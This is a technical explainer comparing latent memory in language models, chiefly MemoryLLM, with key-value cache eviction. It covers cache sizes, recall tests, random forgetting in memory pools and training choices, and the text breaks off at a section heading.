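# How memory-augmented language models retain facts over long distances, compared with key-value cache eviction

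## What a language model keeps of text it has already read

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To answer a question about a document it has read, it needs some record of that document. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this record is the key-value cache (KV cache), a store of numbers that grows with every word. For a text as long as a novel, the cache can take up more memory than the model itself. Two lines of research aim to reduce this memory use. KV eviction deletes the cache entries that seem least useful. Latent memory compresses the text, piece by piece, into a separate set of vectors that remain after the text is discarded. Both methods lose information, and researchers test them by asking the model about a single fact it read many thousands of words earlier.

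### Tokens, hidden states and attention

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, is a convenient example because much of the research on memory builds on it. Its tokens average 3.94 characters of English, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It accepts about 128,000 tokens at a time, or roughly half a million characters.

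The model turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers and passes it through 32 layers, each of which revises it. These successive vectors are the token's hidden states. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Space*, describe this process as a path through a continuous space, at the end of which the model converts the vectors into a probability for every possible next token. A hidden state starts as a generic representation of a word fragment, and the layers add context to it. By the middle layers, the vector for "she" may well carry information about which woman the text means.

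Context moves between tokens through attention, an operation in every layer. From each token's hidden state the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The output for the token at position $t$ is

$$o_t = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q_t K^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) V$$

where $q_t$ is the token's query, the rows of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values of all tokens up to $t$, and $d_h$ is the length of one key. The layer multiplies the query with every key to get a score for each token. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. If a user asks for the name of a ship, the queries at the end of the prompt should match the keys of the sentence that named it, and the values of that sentence then flow into the answer. Since the weights add up to one, the tokens compete.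 Weight that goes to irrelevant passages is weight that the right sentence does not get.

*Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) describes a similar division between keys and values in neuroscience. It treats keys as addresses, which should be easy to tell apart, and values as contents, which should be accurate.

A token in these models attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so later tokens can't change its key or value, and the model can compute both once and store them. A formula in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) implies that Llama-3.1-8B would take about nine seconds to process a 128,000-token prompt from scratch on an Nvidia H100, a data-center GPU, running at 70% of its peak speed. Without a cache, the model would have to repeat that work for every new token of its answer.

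### What the cache costs

Attention runs in several parallel "heads", each with its own short queries, keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads in a layer, but groups of four share one set of keys and values, which leaves eight key-value heads. Each key and each value holds 128 numbers, at two bytes per number. For one token the model therefore stores

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes} = 128 \text{ KiB}$$

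The key-value cache's size per token is the product of two (for keys and values), the number of layers, the key-value heads per layer, the numbers per vector, and the bytes per number. A full context of 128k (131,072) tokens takes 16 GiB. Singh counts 128,000 tokens and uses decimal gigabytes, which gives 16.8 GB, compared with 16.06 GB for the model's weights.

The formula is reliable in practice. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) compared it with a running system for a 36-layer model. The formula gave 144.00 KiB per token, and the serving software's own figures worked out to 143.98. Sharing keys and values between heads makes the cache much smaller. Vicuna-7B, an older model of similar size in which every head keeps its own keys and values, needs 512 KiB per token by the calculation in *Tail-Optimized Caching for LLM Inference* (2025), four times as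 much as Llama-3.1-8B. Such architectural savings reduce the memory needed per token, but the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

An H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory, which leaves room for only three full-length caches once the weights are loaded, and each conversation normally needs its own. The model also has to read the whole cache each time it produces a token. Singh calculates that, for a single conversation with Llama-3.1-8B, reading the cache moves more data than reading the weights once the context exceeds about 122,500 tokens.

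Half a million characters of plain English fit in half a megabyte, but the key-value cache for them is about 33,000 times larger. The cache stores the results of processing the text. For every token, it holds a key and a value at each layer, and these also reflect the text that came before that token.

### Deleting entries or compressing the text

KV eviction shrinks the cache by deleting the entries of some tokens and leaving the others unchanged. (Storing each number in fewer bits also saves memory, but it keeps every token.) The cache budget sets how much can stay, either as a share of the tokens or as a fixed number of them. A budget of one quarter would cut the 16 GiB cache to 4 GiB, but the cache would still grow with the text, whereas a fixed number limits its size. *KV²* (2026) describes the aim as a smaller cache that approximately preserves what the model would have done with the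 full one, so the full cache is the reference for accuracy. Choosing which entries to delete is hard because the deletion usually happens before anyone knows which ones will matter. SnapKV, a 2024 method that later work often uses as its baseline, chooses based on how much attention the end of the prompt gives to the rest.

*MemDefrag* (Yan, Mao and Guo, 2026) describes the simplest form of latent memory, which is built from hidden states. The model processes a chunk of text, here up to 512 tokens, and saves the hidden states that the chunk produces in each layer. It can then discard the text. When a question arrives, the model places the saved vectors before the question's own hidden states in each layer and attends to them much as it would to earlier tokens. Each saved vector in a layer is called a memory token, and each write of a chunk is called an update.

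The simplest latent memory keeps a hidden state for every token, so it compresses nothing and takes more room than a key-value cache. A hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, while the keys and values of one token in one layer total 2,048. A latent memory therefore uses fewer bytes than the full cache only when each memory token stands for more than two tokens of text. MemoryLLM, the 2024 system that established the approach, trains the model to compress text this way. It also keeps the number of memory tokens constant by discarding old ones at random as new ones arrive. This arguably saves more space than the compression, since the memory doesn't grow as the model reads more.

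*Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general trade-off: a cache preserves each token with high fidelity but grows, while a compact state can retain information from much further back but compresses it more. This seems right as a first approximation, though it doesn't specify how much fidelity a given system loses, or where.

Definitions of latent memory vary. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as anything carried in a model's internal representations. This includes the KV cache, so both MemoryLLM and SnapKV qualify, but the paper distinguishes MemoryLLM, which generates new vectors to represent a text, from SnapKV, which prunes existing vectors. The narrower usage, which covers only vectors written to remain after their text is gone, is more helpful for comparing the two approaches.

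### Stored text and trained weights

A model can also get at past information in two quite different ways, and latent memory is easily confused with both.

One way to keep text is to save it outside the model, search it when a question comes, and paste the best passages into the prompt. This is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Many products that advertise "memory" for chatbots work this way, often storing summaries or extracted facts instead of the original wording. People can read and correct such a store, and Wang, Krotov and colleagues (2025) concede in *M+* that its owner can easily swap the model underneath. A latent memory allows neither, because only the model that wrote its vectors can use them. But saved text has to go through the whole model again each time it is used, and Wang and colleagues argue that text is a redundant format for storing information. The half-megabyte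 above suggests some caution about that argument, since plain text is by far the smallest of the stores considered here. Latent memory mainly saves the work of re-reading.

The other way is to train the facts into the weights, the fixed parameters that the model uses for every input. The model then doesn't need to store or search anything when it answers a question. But training is expensive, and learning new facts can make the model forget old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *MEMORYLLM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) keeps the weights static after training, for knowledge that should not change, and puts new information in the memory vectors. It updates these vectors by running the model forward on the new text, without further training.

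### Writing, keeping and reading

A language model can lose a fact from an early page when the fact is written to memory, while it is stored, or when it is read back. The system may record the fact badly, for instance when compression makes a date less precise or drops a name. It may later delete the record. If the record remains, the model may still fail to find it or use it. Psychologists divide human memory in much the same way, into encoding, storage and retrieval.

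Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MemFail*, apply a similar scheme to text-based memory systems. They distinguish failures of summarizing, storing and retrieving, and add a fourth kind in which the model receives the right memory but still answers wrongly. They attribute this fourth kind to the model rather than the memory. The distinction is clear enough with a text store, because a search program finds the memory and the language model uses it. In a KV cache or a latent memory, the same attention operation does both, so it makes more sense to count finding and using together as reading.

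Separating these stages is useful because, in the best measurements, losses are not spread evenly across them. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each. The answers were random codes, which no model could guess or know from training. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, answered from several kinds of text memory. To locate the losses, Goyal and Ray first gave the model the correct item from the store, bypassing the search, and then the original event, bypassing the store as well. The gain in accuracy at each stage measured the loss caused by the bypassed step. When a model had condensed the history into notes, 80% of the lost accuracy came from writing. When the system kept the original text and searched it, 81% came from retrieval. Two systems with similarly low scores can therefore need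 different repairs. The study tested only text memories, so these percentages do not measure losses in memories stored as vectors.

Writing to memory is hardly an issue for KV eviction, because the entries are exactly what the model would have computed anyway, and those that survive remain exact. The risk lies in deleting entries, which Singh stresses cannot be undone. A sliding window, for example, drops each token's entries once a set number of newer tokens has arrived. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) tested Mistral 7B, whose window holds 4,096 tokens. The model still worked with prompts of 32,000 tokens, but it never retrieved a fact from further back than the window. Qwen2.5-7B, which keeps all entries, retrieved facts at every distance tested. The test used only two or three facts per position. Tokens inside the window had attended to earlier tokens when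 the model processed them, so their hidden states could have carried some trace of the fact, but any such trace was not enough for the model to answer correctly in these trials.

When a model keeps its full key-value cache, it loses nothing in writing or keeping, so the facts it still misses in long prompts are failures of reading. Zhoubian and colleagues note a persistent gap between the context length that a model nominally accepts and the length it uses effectively. *Key-value memory in the brain* argues that interference during retrieval likewise limits human recall more than erasure does.

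Problems in writing to memory can also cause failures in reading from it. In an experiment in *Memory in the Loop* (2026), language-model agents saved five facts to a text store and later had to recall them. The store kept every fact, but the agents recalled only 3.6 to 4.8 of the five on average. They had saved the same facts several times in different words, and each search returned at most eight entries, so duplicates crowded out other facts. A filter that blocked duplicates before they were saved raised recall to between 4.8 and 5.0.

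Investigators could diagnose that case because they could read the store directly. They can check an evicted cache in a similar way, since a program can list which tokens' entries remain. A latent memory is much harder to check. A program can log random deletions, but no one can inspect a block of vectors and see whether it still holds the name of a ship, so the model's answers are the main evidence of what the memory contains.

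## How recall of a distant fact is tested

Distant recall is tested by asking a model about a fact it read much earlier. Details of the set-up can change the score a lot, and published tests differ in most of them.

### Injecting a fact and asking for it later

The code repository *MemoryLLM & M+* by wangyu-ustc contains a small example that illustrates the retention test. A short passage describes a picnic at which David mentioned several times that he likes eating apples. The tester writes this passage to the model's latent memory in one update and discards the text. The passage must be longer than 16 tokens because shorter writes disturb the memory. The tester then writes some number of unrelated passages to the memory, one update each, and asks what fruits David likes. The answer counts as correct if it contains the word "apples".

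One passage gives only a right or wrong answer at each distance. The tester therefore repeats the procedure with many passages, each with its own question, and plots the share of correct answers against the injection distance, which is the number of updates or tokens between the fact and the question. Asking a question doesn't write anything to the memory, so a single run can test recall after every update. To test a model with an ordinary key-value cache in the same way, the tester puts the passages one after another into a long prompt, with the question at the end.

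Wang and colleagues tested MemoryLLM on facts from Wikipedia. They used 2,250 questions from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension dataset that pairs each question with a passage that answers it, and 1,004 from NaturalQA (also known as Natural Questions). They chose questions with answers of at most three tokens from SQuAD and at most four from NaturalQA. NaturalQA gives a long and a short answer to each question, so they used the long one as the passage and the short one as the correct answer. The model generated ten tokens, and its response counted as correct if the answer appeared within them. Wang and colleagues injected the passage at step 1 and tracked accuracy over 20 updates. SQuAD passages are mostly 300 to 500 tokens long, according to their M+ paper, so 20 of them cover a modest distance of about 6,000 to 10,000 tokens.

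Short answers can be graded mechanically, though they probably bias the test towards names, dates and numbers. The grading was also strict, accepting only the first of the several answers that SQuAD lists for many questions.

In MemoryLLM's ablation study, accuracy at step 1 was 46% on NaturalQA and 39% on SQuAD. No later passage had displaced anything yet, so the misses must come from writing the fact to memory, from reading it back, or from the strict grading. The decline in accuracy after step 1 reflects how well the model keeps facts, although reading them may also get harder as more passages compete for attention.

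### What the model would have answered anyway

A model that has never heard of David might well guess correctly that his favorite fruit is apples, so testers also ask the model the same questions with nothing injected. The result is the floor accuracy, which Wang and colleagues call "borderline" accuracy. Yan and colleagues measured floors of 14.6% on NaturalQA and 7.4% on SQuAD, using a question set filtered to limit what the model already knew. The floor depends on the model, the question set and the grading rule, so one paper's floor can't be applied to another paper's results.

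Suppose a model knows a share $f$ of the answers without the passages, and memory supplies a share $r$ of the rest. Its accuracy is then $a = f + (1-f)\,r$, which gives

$$r = \frac{a - f}{1 - f}$$

With a floor of 14.6%, an accuracy of 50% means the model recalled about 41% of the facts it didn't already know. Plots that divide each score by the score at step 1 can be even more misleading if the floor isn't subtracted first. A model that starts at 46% with a floor of 15% would still appear to retain about a third of the facts after forgetting all of them.

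A memory can sometimes make answers worse, although the formula assumes it never does. In one experiment by Yan and colleagues, a latent memory without compression scored 9.4% on NaturalQA after 20 updates, several points below the floor, because the stored vectors had started to interfere with the model's own knowledge.

Wang and colleagues also compared their results with an idealized forgetting curve. If each update replaces $K$ of the $N$ memory tokens in a layer at random, the expected share of the passage's tokens left at step $t$ is $(1-K/N)^{t-1}$. They assumed that the gain over the floor shrinks in the same proportion:

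$$\text{gain}_t = (a_1 - f)\left(1 - \frac{K}{N}\right)^{t-1}$$

where $a_1$ is the accuracy at step 1. For their model, with $N$ = 7,680 and $K$ = 256, about 53% of the gain should remain at step 20. The paper describes the curve as a theoretical upper bound, but it isn't strictly one, since a model may answer correctly after losing a few of a passage's memory tokens. On SQuAD the measured accuracy did exceed the curve at step 2. Later it fell below, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a partly damaged memory may still contain the fact without letting the model produce the exact answer.

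A wrong answer is weak evidence that a model has lost a fact. Some evidence for this comes from facts trained into a model's weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tracked the probability that a model gave to a learned statement, as well as its answers to questions. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact after learning others, yet a median of 69% of the original rise in the statement's log-probability remained. Latent memories work differently, so the 69% figure doesn't transfer to them.

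Language models train on Wikipedia, so they may already know test facts taken from it. One way around this is to inject false statements. Bennett, Zollo and Zemel (2026), in *Tell Me What To Learn*, used CounterFACT, a collection of 21,918 statements with deliberately false answers, such as that Angola is in Antarctica. If the model later places Angola in Antarctica, it almost certainly got this from the injected text. They also checked neighboring facts, such as that Kenya is in Africa, to make sure the update had not changed them. Even with false facts, the baseline score is not always zero, as MemoryLLM scored 15.7% on 2,000 CounterFACT statements before reading any of them.

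The drawback of a false fact is that the model may have already learned the true one. It might store and find the statement about Antarctica and still answer "Africa" because its training favors that. *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) found that recall can get worse when a prompt contains information that differs from the training data. Invented facts avoid this conflict because the model has not learned a different answer. Goyal and Ray's artificial histories used random codes for this purpose. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) also used invented codes and offered four answers to choose from, so random guessing would score about 25%. But codes differ from ordinary prose, and a memory trained to compress prose may do worse on them than on names. Synthetic documents that read like web pages would be a compromise. *FictionalQA* provides some, which were made for research on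 how models memorize facts in training.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Stream Stability from Long-Term Recall in Language Models*, propose what seems to me the cleanest control.

The tester prepares two versions of the text that differ only in the fact being tested, such as whether David likes apples or pears. The model's answers count as recall only if they change to match the fact in each version. A model that has kept no trace of the passage gives the same answer both times, apart from any randomness in how it picks words, so it cannot pass by guessing or using prior knowledge.

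### The needle in a haystack

The best-known recall test is Greg Kamradt's *Needle In A Haystack* (2023), which is slightly older than MemoryLLM. Its code hides one sentence, the needle, in a long and unrelated text, the haystack, and asks the model about it. The documentation for *NIAH* in LOOM-Scope, a toolkit for evaluating models, describes repeating this for many context lengths and many depths in the document, which produces a grid of results. In *LLM Context Length Testing*, an early spreadsheet for GPT-4, many cells read 100% and the others range from 0% to 85%.

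The needle test, like the retention test, measures whether a model can recall a single fact after a stretch of irrelevant text. A needle at relative depth $d$ in a text of $L$ tokens lies $(1-d)L$ tokens before the question, so a needle a quarter of the way into 128,000 tokens has an injection distance of 96,000. The needle test varies length and depth separately, whereas a retention test that always injects its target first can increase the distance only by lengthening the text.

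The standard needle test keeps the whole text in the prompt. With a full cache, it therefore tests only whether the model can read a fact from that text. It tests whether the fact was retained only when an eviction method has deleted part of the cache. The retention test designed for MemoryLLM removes the text after each update, so the model can answer only from its memory.

A needle can be easy to find for reasons that have little to do with memory. One needle in *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* is about the best thing to do in San Francisco, and the question repeats that phrase almost word for word. Chroma, a company that sells a search database, points out this overlap in the original test. Shared wording probably makes it easier for attention to find the needle. The retention test partly shares this problem, because the question about David repeats his name and the verb.

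### Choices that change the score

A comparison between latent memory and KV eviction depends heavily on whether the question is visible when the system selects what to keep. MemoryLLM writes each passage to memory before any question is asked, while SnapKV selects cache entries using the end of the prompt, which is where the question appears in a standard needle test. Cao and colleagues argue that the question should stay hidden during compression, since a compressor could otherwise save just the passage with the answer, and the test would measure selection instead of long-term memory. Query-aware compression is realistic for someone who asks one question about one document, but we learn little from it about a system that must answer questions long after reading.

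The position of the target fact can accidentally favor a method. StreamingLLM, an eviction method that Cao and colleagues tested, always keeps the cache entries for the first four tokens and a window of recent ones. A fact in those first positions would never leave the cache, so Cao and colleagues placed all targets elsewhere. With a window of 2,048 tokens, StreamingLLM then recalled 97 to 98% of targets inside the window and 26% at twice that distance, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Its text prediction stayed almost as good over 128,000 tokens as over the first 2,000, so good text prediction is little evidence of recall.

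Yan and colleagues shuffled the stored passages after every update so that the target was not always first. This removes one position bias, but the oldest passage may then sit right next to the question. The number of updates, plotted on the horizontal axis, is therefore more a measure of how much the memory contains than of how far back the fact lies.

Testers also filter their questions, sometimes by opposite criteria. wangyu-ustc later removed questions that Llama3-8B could answer without help. This lowers the score that Llama3-8B and its close relatives can get without the passage, though other models may have learned different facts. For M+, Wang and colleagues removed questions that gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, failed to answer. They describe these questions as ambiguous, which suggests that gpt-4o-mini was given the passage. If so, the filter removes defective questions and raises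 the highest score a system could reach. If gpt-4o-mini instead answered from its own knowledge, the filter favored well-known facts and raised the score a model can get without the passage.

Grading rules have a similar effect. Yan and colleagues let the model generate 32 tokens, instead of the ten allowed in the original test, and searched the output for the answer string. A longer response is more likely to contain that string by chance. Under a plain string search, a response of "1066" would count as correct when the answer is "10".

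Recalling a fact is harder when the unrelated passages resemble the target. The MemoryLLM tests draw targets from a dataset's validation set and distractors from its training set, which makes a distractor less likely to repeat the answer. But a passage about medieval France is easier to tell apart from one about David's picnic than passages about ten other people's favorite fruits would be. Chroma also stresses that the type of irrelevant content matters. Cao and colleagues recommend including many facts with similar keys, facts that a later passage revises, and questions about things that never appeared. Those questions identify models that answer even when they don't have the information.

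One system can also outperform another because it has more memory. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, a system that searched an external store recalled 78% of targets from eight windows back, while a learned memory of fixed size recalled 46%. The first system could keep old records outside the cache, so Cao and colleagues ask testers to count all stored state, wherever it is kept, and to report how long it takes to search.

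Finally, small samples leave a lot of room for chance. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent questions, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 questions, the number used for M+, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 5 points and a 95% interval of about 40% to 60%. The standard error falls to 2.2 points with the 500 questions used by Yan and colleagues, and to 1.1 with MemoryLLM's 2,250 from SQuAD. *Thinking Outside the Box* ran 100 trials per model for each combination of distances. Guessing would score 25% on average, with a standard error of 4.3 points, so a single score of 33% could still be the result of guessing.

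Comparing two methods on the same questions is somewhat more precise than using separate sets, because only the questions on which the methods disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If they disagree on 20 out of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, compared with about 7 for separate sets of 100 questions each at 50% accuracy. Retention curves need more caution because they usually reuse the same questions at every distance. An unusually easy sample therefore raises the whole curve, and a smooth curve is not evidence that the estimates are precise.

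## MemoryLLM: a fixed pool of memory vectors that forgets at random

MemoryLLM adds a memory pool to an ordinary transformer, and the pool stays the same size however much text the model reads. Wang and colleagues built it on Llama-2-7B, an earlier Meta model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has its own pool of $N$ = 7,680 memory tokens, so the whole memory contains

$$32 \times 7{,}680 \times 4{,}096 \approx 1.007 \text{ billion}$$

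numbers. (The paper prints 1.066 billion, probably by mistake.) At two bytes per number, the pool takes about 2 GB. Every attention head in Llama-2-7B keeps its own keys and values, which cost 512 KiB per token, so the same 2 GB would hold a full key-value cache for only 3,840 tokens of text. A model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, describes a later version built on Llama-3-8B, with 12,800 memory tokens per layer and 1.67 billion numbers in total.

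### Writing a chunk

An update runs a chunk of text through the layers in order, much as in ordinary reading. For a chunk of 512 tokens, the following happens in each layer:

1. The model takes the last $K$ = 256 memory tokens from the layer's pool and places them before the chunk's 512 hidden states.
2. The layer processes this sequence, so each token of the chunk can attend to the 256 memory tokens and to earlier tokens of the chunk.
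3. The chunk's outputs go on to the next layer, and the last 256 of them also become new memory tokens for the current layer.
4. The model deletes 256 randomly chosen memory tokens from the layer's old pool, closes the gaps, and appends the new ones at the end.

The compression happens in step 3, where the model discards the first 256 positions of the chunk. A fact stated there can remain in memory only if later tokens attended to it and incorporated it into their hidden states. A memory token can therefore draw on everything in the chunk up to its own position, rather than summarizing two particular neighboring words.

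Running the whole pool through each layer during an update would take much more computation, so the model uses only the last 256 memory tokens. A larger pool therefore doesn't slow writing. After a full-length update, however, those 256 tokens all come from the previous chunk, so the model has direct access to only that chunk when it writes the next one. M+ writes the same way, and Wang and colleagues give this limited attention between chunks as one reason it scores lower than plain Llama-3.1-8B on two of six question sets with shorter documents.

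A chunk of fewer than 256 tokens produces too few outputs to fill all the new places, so the model fills the rest with reprocessed versions of the memory tokens it took from the pool. As the paper describes the rule, the update still deletes 256 old memory tokens, so a short chunk deletes as many as a long one.

A layer's new memory tokens are its outputs, but the layer later reads them as inputs. A transformer layer's inputs and outputs normally differ, so an unmodified model might not be able to use these tokens well. Wang and colleagues told the paper's reviewers that training has to bring the vectors of neighboring layers into the same distribution, because otherwise the model could not recognize its memory tokens.

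### Reading the whole pool

In each layer, every token of a question attends to all $N = 7{,}680$ memory tokens and to the earlier tokens of the question, with no search step to narrow the pool first. A question of $n$ tokens needs up to $n \times (n + N)$ attention scores per head, so the computation grows linearly with the size of the pool. It stays the same whether the model has read one chunk or ten thousand. Wang and colleagues report that one 48 GB GPU or two 40 GB GPUs can run the model at any input length.

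The pool already contains vectors from training when the first chunk arrives. A newly written chunk makes up 256 of the 7,680 memory tokens in a layer, or 3.3%, and competes with all the others for attention. The layer also reads the vectors at different positions from where it computed them, a problem common to latent memories of this kind.

### How fast a chunk disappears

In each update, every old memory token has the same chance $K/N$ of being deleted. It therefore survives one update with probability $1 - K/N$. The choices in different updates are independent, so these probabilities multiply, and the average share of a chunk's memory tokens left after $t$ further updates is

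$$s(t) = \left(1 - \frac{K}{N}\right)^{t}$$

With $N/K$ = 30, about 130 of a chunk's original 256 memory tokens (51%) remain after 20 updates, 93 (36%) after 30 and 9 (3%) after 100. Half are gone after 20.4 updates, or about 10,500 tokens of text if every chunk is full.

After $N/K$ updates, the model has written as many new vectors as the pool can hold. The share of old ones left at that point approaches a constant as the pool grows:

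$$\ln s(N/K) = \frac{N}{K}\ln\left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right) = -1 - \frac{K}{2N} - \dots \;\longrightarrow\; -1$$

so $s$ tends to $1/e$, or about 37%. A queue that always deleted the oldest vectors would behave very differently. It would keep a chunk complete for 29 updates and lose all of it at the thirtieth. A memory token lasts for 29 further updates on average under either rule, so random deletion doesn't make memories last longer overall. It starts to damage a chunk immediately, but it also leaves traces of much older chunks.

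Wang and colleagues took the idea of exponential decay from the Ebbinghaus forgetting curve, a classic description of how people forget. The arithmetic also applies beyond vectors. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, model text-based stores of limited size and also find that how long a store retains information depends on its capacity and on how fast new records arrive.

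Yan and colleagues note that MemoryLLM chooses which vectors to delete at random, separately in each layer. Each text position that enters the pool adds 32 vectors, one per layer, and after 20 updates about 16 remain on average. The chance that all 32 remain, or that none do, is below one in a billion. Random deletion therefore almost never removes a recent memory completely, and the model has to answer from the remaining fragments.

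### Why the model doesn't average old and new vectors

MemoryLLM could instead shrink the old vectors slightly at each update and add the new ones to them, which would also give exponential decay in a pool of fixed size. A reviewer asked why it didn't do this. Wang and colleagues had tried combining old and new vectors and found that it often disrupted both, so much that the model could not fully recover even the chunk it had just written. Random deletion leaves the remaining vectors intact and the latest chunk complete. The explanation is plausible, since a sum of two hidden states need not resemble either of them, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for the comparison.

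Random deletion is harder to justify when the alternative is a rule that deletes the least useful vectors. Yan and colleagues criticize MemoryLLM for losing information indiscriminately, and another reviewer had pointed out that some memories are less important or less used than others. Wang and colleagues agreed and said they were already looking for a better policy. They were more cautious about letting the pool grow, because they attributed the model's stability mainly to extensive training with a single pool size.

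### Training the model to write and read

An off-the-shelf Llama-2-7B can't compress a chunk into 256 vectors per layer, so Wang and colleagues trained it further on C4, a large collection of web pages, for three days on eight A100 GPUs. The model predicts the next word in all three training tasks, but the tasks differ in what it must keep in memory.

The simplest training task splits a document in two. The model writes the first part to memory, then predicts the second. Ideally, each prediction error would adjust both how the model writes to the pool and how it reads from it, but tracing errors back through the whole pool takes too much GPU memory. Training therefore picks at random between two versions of the task. In one, errors adjust how the model writes, but it predicts from only the 256 new memory tokens. In the other, the model predicts from the whole pool, but errors don't adjust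 how it writes.

This task needs only the latest chunk, so another task uses documents longer than 2,048 tokens. The model writes every part of a document except the last into the pool, one after another, and then uses the pool to predict the last part.

The remaining task is meant to reduce forgetting. The model writes most of a document to memory, then writes other, unrelated documents before predicting the end of the original one. To save computation, the training program sets the ending aside, continues with its normal stream of documents and returns to it later. In the published pseudocode, the program appears to use a coin toss at each new document to decide whether to return. If so, three quarters of the returns come after at most one intervening document. The model would then get little practice at recalling anything from 20 or more updates back, which may partly explain why its recall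 of older facts is weak.

During training, the model also keeps writing its training text to the pool, so it always practices with a pool full of old material.

### Recall after 20 updates

In the retention test, the predicted accuracy at step $t$ is the floor $f$ plus the gain expected after $t-1$ further updates:

$$a_t = f + (a_1 - f)\left(1 - \frac{K}{N}\right)^{t-1}$$

where $a_1$ is the accuracy at step 1. The formula in the paper lacks the first $f$. This can't be right, since it would give $a_1 - f$ at step 1 instead of $a_1$, and would eventually fall to zero instead of to the floor. With an accuracy of 46% at step 1 and a floor of 15%, for example, the corrected curve falls to 31% at step 20, while the printed formula gives 31% at step 1 and 16% at step 20.

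The same error is already in the version that Wang and colleagues posted in February 2024. It probably didn't affect the plotted curve, since with the printed formula, accuracy on SQuAD would have exceeded the curve at step 1 as well as step 2.

In the 2024 results, accuracy on both datasets was still above the floor after 20 updates but below the predicted curve. At step 20, a given vector has a 53% chance of surviving. If an answer needs two vectors, the chance that both survive is 28%, compared with a 77% chance that at least one survives if either is enough. Accuracy below the curve suggests that answers often depend on several vectors, though it could also mean that the model has more trouble picking out the surviving vectors as their share of the pool shrinks.

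Yan and colleagues later tested the version with 12,800 memory tokens per layer. The larger pool forgets more slowly because $N/K$ is 50. The last column gives the share of the target's vectors that should remain according to the formula.

| Updates | NaturalQA | SQuAD | Vectors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.4% | 29.0% | 83% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 24.2% | 68% |
| 30 | 18.4% | 20.2% | 56% |
| 40 | 18.0% | 19.0% | 45% |
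| 50 | 17.4% | 15.4% | 37% |

The floors were 14.6% on NaturalQA and 7.4% on SQuAD. On SQuAD, the gain over the floor fell by 63% between 10 and 50 updates, while the number of surviving vectors should have fallen by 55%, so deletion could explain most of the decline. Deletion can't explain most of the decline on NaturalQA, where accuracy was within four points of the floor after 20 updates, when about two thirds of the vectors were still in the pool. These gains over the floor are approximate because Yan and colleagues report one floor per dataset rather than one per model.

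### Losses in writing

Much of the loss occurs before MemoryLLM deletes anything. With Yan and colleagues' uncompressed latent memory, a model answered 73.2% of NaturalQA questions and 77.6% of SQuAD questions at the first step, compared with 46% and 39% in MemoryLLM's ablation study. These tests used different base models and grading, but MemoryLLM also did worse from the earliest steps in Yan and colleagues' own comparison. They attribute this to MemoryLLM's fixed compression.

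However, compression may not be the main cause. The uncompressed memory used a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions, which probably helps with answering questions. Wang and colleagues also told reviewers that storing 512 memory tokens per chunk, one for each token of text, gave similar accuracy to storing 256. If halving the number of vectors were the problem, storing 512 should have improved accuracy.

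Compressing further clearly hurts accuracy. Wang and colleagues also tried 128 memory tokens per chunk, and they tried giving memory to only some of the layers. All accuracies below are for step 1.

| Configuration | NaturalQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| $K$ = 256, memory in every layer | 46% | 39% |
| $K$ = 128, memory in every layer | 34% | 25% |
| $K$ = 256, memory in the last half of the layers | 39% | 22% |
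| Memory in one layer | about the floor | about the floor |

The model evidently needs memory throughout its depth, although these results don't explain why a single layer is almost useless.

Short statements are much easier to write into MemoryLLM's memory than passages. After reading a false statement from CounterFACT, the model gave the false answer 98.5% of the time, up from 15.7% before. When the question was reworded, it gave the false answer 82.2% of the time. But accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 82.1% to 57.0%, so a new statement can also affect answers to unrelated questions.

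### The choice of pool size and chunk size

According to the decay formula, a larger $N$ or a smaller $K$ should slow forgetting, and the ablations support this. Wang and colleagues compared pools of 2,560, 5,120 and 7,680 memory tokens per layer with $K$ = 256. The formula predicts that 14%, 38% and 53% of a chunk's vectors, respectively, remain at step 20. Larger pools retained a greater share of their initial accuracy. With a pool of 5,120, the model also retained more with $K$ = 256 than with $K$ = 512.

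The retention curves omit $K$ = 128 because its initial accuracy was so low. But it would forget only half as fast as $K$ = 256 and might do better at long distances. If accuracy followed the predicted curve, with floors of about 15% on NaturalQA and 7% on SQuAD, $K$ = 128 would overtake $K$ = 256 in the full-size pool after about 29 further updates on NaturalQA and 34 on SQuAD. The best $K$ therefore depends on how far back the model needs to remember, and a test that stops at 20 updates favors the larger $K$.

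Wang and colleagues also tested the model on LongBench, a collection of question-answering tasks over long documents. MemoryLLM beat the other models they tried on four of six datasets when it could read longer inputs, and its scores kept improving as the inputs grew to 16,000 tokens. This is indirect evidence that text from many updates back still helped. But MemoryLLM did about as well when it read 4,000 tokens selected from the whole document by BM25, a standard keyword search. This method scored higher on three datasets and lower on three, averaging 23.5 compared with 24.1 for reading 16,000 tokens into memory.

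### What 650,000 updates tested

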